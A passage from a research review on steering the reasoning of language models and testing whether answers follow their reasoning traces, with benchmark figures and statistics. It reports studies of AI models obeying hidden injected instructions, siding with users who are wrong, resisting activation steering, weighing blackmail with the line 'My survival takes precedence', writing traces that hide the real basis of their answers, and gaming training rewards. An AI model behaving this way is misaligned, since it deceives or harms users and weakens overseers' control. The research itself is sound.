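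These gains are hard to separate from the token limit. The unsteered model's accuracy more than tripled when the limit rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so many of its failures must have been traces that ran out of tokens. The new vector shortened the average output from 1,547 words to 1,008, so part of the improvement may come only from more traces reaching an answer within the limit. The improvement could shrink without a token limit. Zhuang and colleagues also chose the cut-off of eight in ten by its accuracy on MATH-500, the test they used for the main result, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

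### Separating one strategy from another

Even genuine examples can produce a mixed vector, because a passage where a model backtracks often expresses doubt as well. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large stock:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant, the f's are the features, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one token. If a feature corresponds to a single idea, an operator can use it as a steering vector. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the last layer of R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, with 50 active at a time.

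Finding the useful features among so many is difficult. Fang and colleagues first calculated which words each feature makes more likely, and kept the features that did this for at least two of a strategy's keywords. This left 143 features in one model and 357 in the other. They then steered with each of these on a small set of problems and kept the one that worked best for each strategy.

The experiments tested five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking a result by another method, and trying out an assumption. Each model continued an existing trace for 512 tokens with and without steering, and three language models voted on whether the steered version showed the strategy more clearly. The table gives the share of comparisons that the steered version won, averaged over both steered models and all five strategies.

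| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of the keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting an instruction in the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Steering vector | 62% | 72% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

Steering with features beat inserted text by the widest margin for backtracking and for checking a result by another method. On AIME, an instruction made Qwen3-8B backtrack more clearly in 12% of cases, while the feature did so in 78%. For trying out an assumption, the margin was only 4 points. Fang and colleagues picked the features by their effect on keywords, but the features must do more than raise the probability of those words, because doing only that often added a word such as "another" without changing the reasoning.

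They also tried to correct wrong answers. After a failed attempt, they added "wait", as in budget forcing, and steered the continuation towards a strategy that a separate program had chosen for the problem. R1-Llama-8B then corrected 33% of its wrong answers on MATH500, compared with 21% when it simply continued. The average gain over both models and three tests was 7 points. But every response in this experiment started out wrong, so the results don't show whether steering would also make a model abandon right answers. That matters because an operator usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. Calculating selectivity would require steering continuations of correct responses too.

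### Predicting a behaviour before it appears

Ward and colleagues got their best vectors from tokens before the behaviour. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They argue that most steering vectors come from text that already shows a behaviour, so the vectors capture what the behaviour looks like after the decision and may contain little information about whether the model is heading towards it.

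To test this, they sampled ten continuations after every sentence of many responses to estimate how likely the final answer was to show the behaviour at each point. The behaviours included refusing a request, obeying an instruction hidden in data, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. In one refusal test, the model complied in 70% of continuations when its response opened with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

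Kortukov and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict these probabilities. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on activations from final answers did much worse on the early parts of a trace.

Their steering method selects among sentences the model itself writes, rather than adding anything to its activations. For each sentence, the model writes several candidates, the probe scores them, and the software keeps the one that makes the desired behaviour most likely. This requires generating several times as much text. R1-Llama-8B normally chose a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one in 46.2% of cases, and the method could raise this to 88.9% or lower it to 5.1%. The effect was weaker elsewhere. Qwen3-14B normally obeyed hidden instructions in 79.3%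 of cases, and the method could only raise this to 87.7% or lower it to 72.7%.

On R1-Llama-8B, Kortukov and colleagues compared sentence selection with ordinary steering vectors set to the greatest strength that spoiled fewer than 10% of additional outputs. Sentence selection had a stronger effect on three behaviours, about the same effect on one and a slightly weaker effect on two. Steering vectors raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, in 9 of 12 cases, while sentence selection raised it in one.

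With gpt-oss-20b, steering vectors had a stronger effect than sentence selection on three behaviours but made almost every output unusable on the other three. The paper reports that sentence selection caused no loss of quality on those other three, yet its results list 18% of outputs as unusable when sentence selection pushed the model towards seeking wealth. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to steering vectors, since they were taken only from final answers. A vector from earlier in the trace, like Ward and colleagues', might have done better.

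### RealControlBench and the comparison with prompting

Most of these experiments chose behaviours that suit the method under test. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, published in October 2026, set common tasks for several activation methods and compared them all with a plain instruction in the prompt. The benchmark has five parts:

- Instruction following uses five constraints on the answer: lowercase only, one sentence, no commas, a question at the end, or the closing words "Hope this helps!"
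- Tool use tests whether a model calls a tool, asks for missing details or declines because no tool fits. It also checks whether the model succeeds once the missing detail or tool arrives, and how it manages in longer conversations where the tools actually run.
- Reasoning performance is accuracy on mathematics problems. The vectors come from MATH500, and AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 test whether the effect carries over.
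- Reasoning length measures how much shorter the reasoning becomes and whether the answers stay right.
- Safety awareness asks the model to judge whether an agent's next command is safe, given what has happened so far.

The activation methods include the difference of means, two methods based on the main direction of variation in the activations, and the weights of a linear probe. Another method, ITI, shifts the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Cai and colleagues tested these on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and also tested a sparse-autoencoder feature on Gemma. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, with the best activation method chosen separately for each row.

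| Test | No steering | Prompt | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Tool use, first decision | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Tool use, success after follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Tool use, long conversations | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| MATH500 | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
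| Change in reasoning length | 0% | −41.5% | −3.2% |
| Safety judgments | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

Prompting beat the activation methods by a wide margin on instruction following in all three models. No activation method ever got a model to end with "Hope this helps!" This part of the test favours prompting, because the prompt states the constraint while a steered model is given only the question. The result is still a fair guide to which method to use, because an operator who wants a sentence at the end of an answer can ask for it.

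In every model, prompting also had the highest follow-up success and shortened the reasoning the most. On Llama, one activation method shortened the reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

Activation methods did better in the other rows, but mostly by small margins, and the table favors them by using the best of five each time. Their lead over prompting in long conversations was 6 out of 600. On MATH500, they solved 8 more of the 280 problems than the unsteered model. On AIME 2024, the best method solved 8 of 30 problems and the unsteered model solved 3, but the plain difference of means also solved 3. The lead on safety judgments matters little, since these are yes-or-no questions and no method in any model was right much more than half the time.

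The way Cai and colleagues built the vectors may have weakened the activation methods. For the length test, GPT-5.1 wrote both the long and the short solutions. For the mathematics test, the vector is the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the model's own ordinary traces, so it may partly represent differences in how the two models write. Zhuang and colleagues built their vector from the steered model's own traces and shortened that model's output by about a third. They used a different and much smaller model, so the source of the examples is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

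Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and likewise found prompting hard to beat. The clearest exceptions are habits within the trace, such as backtracking, where Fang and colleagues found that inserted instructions often failed. RealControlBench doesn't test those habits directly.

### Better reasoning or a different style

A model can backtrack less and answer more problems within a token limit without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that represents correctness itself and tried to steer with it.

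Researchers trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a version of the numbers game Countdown. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it begins with 10 × 50 = 500, it can subtract 75 and finish. A bad move can use up numbers it needs, and it then has to go back. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers can label each step as on or off track, which ordinary mathematics problems don't allow.

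The activations contained a good deal of information about whether a trace would succeed. Given a random successful trace and a random failed one, a probe applied near the end of each would rate the successful one higher about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steering with these directions barely improved accuracy at best. Nwadike and colleagues took directions from probes and from differences of means, and trained vectors to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, the token position, the strength and the number of attention heads. In one of the better results, a difference-of-means vector corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 4 others wrong. A probe vector applied to all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. When they steered more frequently, more answers changed, mostly for the worse.

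The vectors did change the length of the traces, how often the model backtracked, and whether its final expression was well formed. In this model, steering changed how the model searched without improving the search. A direction can indicate whether reasoning is going well without being a cause of it.

This result is a good reason not to infer from a probe's accuracy that steering along the same direction will help, but it may not hold for larger models. The smallest R1 model has 500 times as many parameters, and a network that has learned only one number game may lack some means of self-correction that a larger one has. Phan and colleagues' vector for error recovery did make larger models better at finding mistakes.

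Steering towards high-quality reasoning in somewhat larger models has had small effects on accuracy. In *GeoSteer*, Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) trained a network to score partial solutions from a model's activations, then shifted the activations in the direction that raised the score. Across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.9 points on average, and GPT-4o's preference for the steered reasoning rose by 4.5 points. The gain in preference is of some use to an operator who has to check the reasoning, but it is not a gain in accuracy.

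The larger gains in accuracy have more ordinary explanations. Zhuang and colleagues' model wasted fewer tokens on reflection, and Fang and colleagues' models got another chance at problems they had already failed. Both gains are useful, but they come from steering a behavior that affects accuracy under the test conditions. With a generous token limit, or when the first answer was right, the same change could have no effect or reduce accuracy.

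### How strength changes the result

The same vector can do nothing, help or ruin the output, depending on α. Zhuang and colleagues published a series of strengths for the unfiltered SEAL vector on MATH-500, with the limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Strength α | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −100 | 42.6% |
| −50 | 34.8% |
| −20 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 18.2% |
| +20 | 12.6% |
| +50 | 7.0% |
| +70 | 3.8% |

Accuracy was still rising at −100, the strongest suppression tested, so the results don't show where too much suppression begins to hurt. Accuracy fell when reflection was increased, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model wrote nonsense or reasoned sensibly and reached the length limit before answering. More reflection makes traces longer, and longer traces often end without an answer under this limit.

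Researchers therefore also look at the text. Fang and colleagues began with a high strength for each feature and lowered it until the model stopped repeating itself. Kortukov and colleagues counted the outputs that no longer followed the required format. In their tests, the strongest settings often spoiled many outputs, and leaving those outputs out of the score can make a method look powerful.

The safe range also varies between models of one family. In GeoSteer, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B dropped sharply above a strength of 100, while Qwen3-1.7B did best at 150, where its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.9%. Kazama and colleagues chose this strength using the test problems themselves, which overstates the gain, since one of several settings will probably look good by chance.

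Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable. Zhuang and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 and then multiply it by as much as 100, whereas Kortukov and colleagues scale it to the length of an average activation and multiply it by at most 1.5, so either could be the stronger intervention. It would be more useful to divide the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer, then plot the wanted effect and the share of broken outputs against that ratio.

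### Recovery during a run

When steering is strong enough to affect a model's output but too weak to make the text incoherent, the model sometimes goes off course and then returns while the vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provoked this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by asking five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday topics and steering each answer with a feature unrelated to the question.

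In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while activating a feature for body positions. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering was still on, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

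Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers, so the steering caused the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any answer in which a model returned to the subject without saying so.

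Recovery seemed most common at intermediate steering strengths, where the model had drifted but could still write coherently. The peak rate of 1.0% is uncertain because it represents roughly two of about 226 answers.

The steered model might correct itself only because it reads its own text and notices that it is strange. To check, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did with the same kind of text, so a model can notice the problem without being aware of steering. But after a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did when the experimenters supplied on-topic text of the same length. The on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement.

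An operator can change how often a model recovers from steering. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers that recovered rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the share to 2.8%. Resistance is useful when an intruder is steering the model, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could equally undo steering meant to make the model safer, because the model can't tell the two apart.

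None of their five models was trained for reasoning. Reasoning models may well recover more often, since they already express doubt about errors planted in their traces, but they also write "wait" without steering. A test would have to compare restarts under steering with that normal rate and follow the whole trace. Venhoff and colleagues stopped their models after 1,000 tokens, and Fang and colleagues judged 512-token continuations of AIME traces that average about 15,000 tokens. Those tests would give the same score to a model that returned to its unsteered behavior after 2,000 tokens and one that stayed steered to the end.

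## Whether the answer follows the changed trace

The answer may stay the same even when the trace remains steered to the end. The model computes its answer from both the prompt and the trace, so it may get the answer from the question alone, or determine it early in the trace and not use the text that follows. Editing text the model doesn't use won't change the answer.

Some decisions seem to come before the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool. The probe predicted this with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. Prediction alone doesn't prove a cause, but pushing the activations along the direction of the decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model then often justified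 the new decision in its trace.

The answer and the trace can also diverge during the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose activations already favoured an answer while its written derivation reached a value that matched none of the options. The paper used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens, and cautions that the method may detect a leaning towards an answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

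### Cutting the trace short

The standard tests change the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four of them: cutting the trace short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing the trace, and replacing it with filler. The main model tested was a 175-billion-parameter chat model with no reasoning training, prompted to think step by step. Its traces averaged four sentences, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

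For the first test, they cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer immediately, and counted how often that answer matched the one after the full trace. They plotted this rate against the share of the trace kept, and the score is the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer was the same wherever they cut. The table gives scores for four of the eight sets of questions, alongside the scores for planted mistakes.

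| Questions | Cut short | Planted mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model depended on its trace on algebra problems but hardly at all on easy science questions. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the model's answers without making them much more accurate. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did on seven of the eight sets, perhaps because the larger model could answer more questions without reasoning.

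Difficulty matters in reasoning models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and predicted the final answer by forcing the model to answer, by probing its activations, and by asking another model to read the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, long before the other model could predict the answer from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance. They then improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a moderate gap between them remained for GPT-OSS-120B. An operator who edits the middle of a trace on an easy question may therefore be too late to change the answer.

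Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after each sentence i and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in whatever answer it gave. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i\* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the change. That model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its tokens, depending on the test, while Gemma 4 reached it after only 13% to 23%. These figures exclude questions that a model answered correctly without a trace, where the answer would have settled even earlier. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty.

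A changed answer after a cut can also be an artefact. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) had a model work through a fixed series of steps and cut the text after the second. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 32.6%, below the 44.7% the paper reports for answering from memory without these steps. Missing reasoning can't easily explain a drop below that level. The paper suggests that the cut left the model partway through a required format, unable to reach the marker for the final answer.

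### Planting a mistake

In the second test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model write a wrong version of one sentence, put it in the trace, and let the original model continue to an answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. If it had chosen 7.2%, the option nearest to 6%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

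Planted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight sets. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model rewrites the rest of the trace after a planted mistake, and rewriting can lead to a different answer even when no mistake was planted.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5, then forced an answer without letting the model continue reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the commitment boundary and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. With 50% of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The early part clearly matters more, but the paper's claim that the later part has little or no influence is too strong, because altering half of the later numbers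 changed 28% of answers. The model may have changed its answer because it copied a corrupted result from the end of the trace.

Another approach measures how often a single step is necessary for the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steps were necessary 91% to 93% of the time in school arithmetic, but 36% to 40% of the time when the models judged whether a text was positive or negative. General-purpose models scored below 18%. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but its low-scoring group includes GPT-OSS, which is also a reasoning model.

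### Paraphrase and filler

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of a trace carries information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model continue. Accuracy hardly changed. In a newer experiment by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of several reasoning models, but it also removed most expressions of doubt, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the wording carried hidden information.

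The filler test checks whether a trace helps only because it gives the network more tokens to compute over. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question, and found no gain in accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single "..." and scores a run 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This score shows whether the trace was necessary, but not whether the model used it. A model that can solve the duck problem without a trace will score 0, even if it would have used a written trace when it had one.

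### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Forcing an answer right after a sentence can hide that sentence's importance if it starts a long calculation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model counting the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. The model initially reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to the right answer. An answer forced at that point is still wrong, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

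Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote something else in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of sentence S is the difference between the two distributions of answers:

importance(S) = D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

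Here p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose runs of the duck problem split evenly between $18 and $20 without a certain sentence, and 90% answer $18 with it. The sentence's importance is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that reduced the share answering $18 to 10% would also score 0.51, so an operator also has to look at the rates to see which answer the sentence makes more likely.

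Calculations were the most important sentences when importance was measured by forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more when it was measured by resampling. A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so the model will redo it if someone removes it. This suggests editing the plan instead, though the evidence comes mainly from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems it solved about half the time. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

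A model may also bring a deleted idea back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measure an idea's resilience by counting the resamplings it survives. After each resampling, they search the new text for the closest match in meaning and, if it is close enough, resample from there. They then recalculate importance using only runs in which the idea never returns.

In the blackmail scenario, simple importance was about equal for all kinds of sentence. On the stricter measure, plans had the larger effects. The sentences that read most like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence", hardly affected the decision, scoring only about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappearing within one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding, since a motive could still exist in the activations. A strong correlation doesn't show influence either. In their study of job applications,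 "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time, but the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

Macar and colleagues object to handwritten edits because unfamiliar text can trigger error correction, but their results in mathematics limit this argument. There, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones. A correction to a calculation may depend less on its context than a remark about ethics does.

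They also resampled from traces that left out the reason for an answer. They told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong option, and collected 40 traces in which the model chose that option without mentioning the professor. They then moved the beginning of each trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted option. So editing such a trace could well change the answer, even though its stated reasons are incomplete.

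Tests that only check whether a trace mentions a hint would count a trace that omits it as unfaithful, and their scores vary with the set-up. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the answers they had influenced, compared with 39% in an earlier experiment. The paper's possible explanations for the difference are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model.

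### When a trace counts as evidence

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by the trace as well as the answer, because quite different procedures can produce the same answer. They accept that traces are often unfaithful, but regard this as something to measure and improve. They would use a trace as evidence only if changing a step that should affect the solution changes the answer in a predictable way.

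This test is stricter than most of those above because the answer must change predictably. If someone changes 3 + 4 = 7 to 3 + 4 = 8 in the duck problem, a model that follows its trace should answer $16. An answer of $11 would also be a change, but it would suggest that the edit had merely confused the model. An experimenter can write down the expected answer beforehand and count only the runs that reach it.

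Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity, which requires the steps to be correct and consistent. If a model writes 3 + 4 = 6 and answers $20 because of that error, its trace is faithful but invalid. A trace is valid but unfaithful if the model settles on $18 at once and then writes a correct derivation it doesn't use. A program can check validity by redoing the arithmetic, but checking faithfulness requires an intervention.

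Three training methods aim to make answers depend more on traces. Paul and colleagues (2024) measure how much the intermediate steps contribute to the answer and train the model to increase that contribution. Wang and colleagues (2022) penalise a model whose answer stays the same when they disturb its reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) use interventions to train models to produce traces whose important steps affect the answer, and report gains on school arithmetic.

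### Two readings of an unchanged answer

An answer that survives a planted mistake can mean that the model ignored its trace, or that it read the mistake and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues' test counts both as a lack of dependence on the trace, while a recovery test counts both as success. The answer alone can't decide between them, but the text after the mistake often can. These are possible continuations after someone plants 3 + 4 = 6 in the duck problem:

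| Continuation | Answer | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7", then 16 − 7 = 9 | $18 | The model read the mistake and corrected it |
| 16 − 7 = 9, with no comment | $18 | Unclear: a silent correction, or no use of the planted line |
| 16 − 6 = 10, then 10 × 2 = 20 | $18 | The answer didn't follow the trace |
| 16 − 6 = 10, then 10 × 2 = 20 | $20 | The answer followed the mistake |
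| None, because the experimenter forced an answer | $18 | Unclear |

The third row is the pattern that Phan and colleagues often found in R1 models. The last row applies to any test that closes the trace straight after the change. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, planted mistakes reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 64.1% of its original value, but changed the accuracy of three Claude models by between −3% and 7%. According to the paper, this is consistent with the Claude models' reasoning having no causal role, but doesn't prove it. Without the continuations, it is just as possible that the Claude models corrected the mistakes.

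Macar and colleagues classify the text around an insertion by whether the model continues as before, acknowledges the insertion but keeps its course, or changes its plan. These categories are a useful start, but the window covers only 128 characters after the insertion and may miss a later correction. For planted mistakes, an experimenter should also check whether later steps use the wrong value or the correct one, which is more informative than whether the model writes "wait".

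A written correction may have no effect on the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues found many sentences after the commitment boundary that questioned or rechecked an answer without affecting it. But Boppana and colleagues found backtracking almost only in responses where their probes also detected large shifts between answers. Resampling could show whether a particular correction mattered. The experimenter would return to the point just before "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7", generate many continuations, and keep those that never make the correction. The correction mattered if these continuations mostly answer $20, and was unnecessary if they still answer $18.

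Silent corrections are harder to identify. Bogdan and colleagues block attention to one sentence and measure how the probabilities of later tokens change. This could show whether the model used the planted line. The researchers warn that blocking attention puts the network in an unfamiliar state, so the blocking itself could cause a change.

Confusing the two readings does harm when a test becomes a training reward. *CRoS* (2026) compared several such rewards with an ordinary reward for correct answers. When the reward favoured answers that changed after a planted mistake, 12% of traces contained self-correction, against 18% with the ordinary reward, and exploration steps fell from 80% to 31%. A reward based on cutting traces short produced traces that averaged 350 tokens instead of 1,890 and often failed to derive the answer. A model that fully satisfied the planted-mistake reward would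 change its answer in response to every error, so anyone able to write in its trace could mislead it.

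## Sources of error and limits of access

Some weaknesses affect every kind of test, whether the experimenter changes a prompt, a reasoning trace or a model's activations. Most are fairly easy to check for. The exception is limited access, because outsiders can't run many of these tests on the newest commercial models.

### The choice of problems

Recovery tests often use only problems that every model in the study solves, and tests of helpful text use problems the model almost never solves. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave out most of the problems that a model solves only some of the time, and an operator has the most reason to intervene on those.

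A shared filter also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the study. Adding a weak model removes the hard problems from the common set, so a strong model may look more robust even though it hasn't changed.

The sorting itself relies on few runs. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that it succeeds at most once in eight attempts is

0.8⁸ + 8 · 0.2 · 0.8⁷ ≈ 50%

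so about half of such problems would pass as ones it almost never solves. One in five later runs would then succeed without any help, so the baseline has to be a fresh batch of unaided runs. Separate scores for easy, middling and hard problems show how much the result depends on the filter.

A test that is too easy can't rank the attention heads that all get perfect scores on it. Cai and colleagues had this problem with ITI, one of their steering methods, which picks the heads from which a simple classifier can best tell whether the prompt contains an instruction. For the instruction to end with "Hope this helps!", 650 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads scored 100% on the 40 validation examples. ITI needed only 48, so its choice depended on how the software broke ties, and steering those heads never produced the ending. Cai and colleagues suggest using harder examples and choosing heads by what happens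 when they are steered.

Models may also have seen the problems in training. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a model trained on thousands of similar questions, which may complete a familiar pattern, from one trained on the test question itself, which may recall the answer. A model that remembers $18 from the duck problem can answer $18 whatever an operator writes in its trace, and a recovery test would count that as robustness. Changing the numbers, say to 19 eggs, would show whether the model still recovers as often. Nwadike and colleagues cite Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), who replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants.

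### Mistakes by the scorer

A program can check for capitals almost perfectly, but a search for "wait" will miss a paraphrase such as "that can't be right". A model used as a judge can recognise the paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. In their test of instruction following, Cai and colleagues used a program to check the constraint and then Qwen3-8B to judge whether the responses that passed were coherent and answered the question. Qwen3-8B was also one of the three models under test, so it judged some of its own answers. A second judge from another model family would show whether Qwen3-8B favoured its own answers.

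The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. If the judge catches a share h of the genuine cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

observed rate = f + (h − f) · true rate

If the hit rate (h) and the false-positive rate (f) are the same in both conditions, measurement errors can hide a control effect but can't create one. With h at 90% and f at 12%, a true rise from 40% to 80% is measured as a rise from 43% to 74%, so an effect of 40 points shrinks to 31.

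A judge's errors are more misleading when their rate differs between steered and ordinary traces, which is likely because many interventions change the style of a trace. If a behaviour never occurs but the judge wrongly flags it in 5% of ordinary traces and 15% of steered ones, the steering vector appears to make the behaviour 10 percentage points more frequent.

To detect this, people should label a random sample from each condition, and the experimenters should report both error rates for each condition. A single figure for agreement isn't enough, because if a behaviour occurs in 5% of traces, a judge that never flags it will agree with people 95% of the time. The sample also has to be large. Even with 200 human-labelled traces that don't show the behaviour, an estimated false-alarm rate of 12% is uncertain by about 4.5 points.

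### Repeated runs on the same problem

Suppose an experimenter runs a model eight times on each of 200 problems and finds that it recovers in 75% of the 1,600 runs. If every run were independent, the 95% interval would be

1.96 · √(0.75 · 0.25 / 1,600) ≈ ±2.1 points

But runs on one problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are harder than others. If the correlation between two runs on the same problem is 0.5, a standard shortcut gives the number of independent runs that would carry as much information:

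effective runs = 1,600 / (1 + (8 − 1) · 0.5) ≈ 356

The interval is then about ±4.5 points, more than twice as wide. Two models whose scores differ by 4 points would look clearly different under the wrong calculation, even though they might not differ at all.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pooling repeated answers gives a wrong standard error. He recommends averaging the runs for each problem, then calculating the error from the 200 averages. For groups of related questions, he uses a formula that adds the products of deviations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, attributes this threefold difference to repeated sampling, but Miller measured it on related questions.

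More runs help less than more problems. These are four ways to spend the same 1,600 runs, with the score and correlation from the example:

| Problems | Runs on each | Effective runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 356 | ±4.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 640 | ±3.4 |
| 800 | 2 | 1,067 | ±2.6 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | ±2.1 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year. With the same score and correlation, no number of runs could bring the interval below about ±11 points. All these intervals treat the problems as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, as Miller does. Someone who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore the variation between them, but few operators care only about those 30.

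When estimating uncertainty, experimenters should group continuations by problem, even if they cut a problem's trace at several points. Von Recum and colleagues' 2.9 million continuations come from only 1,157 problems, so their results are less precise than 2.9 million independent samples would give.

Experimenters can recover some precision by comparing conditions problem by problem. For two conditions A and B whose scores have a correlation r across problems, Miller gives

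SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B)

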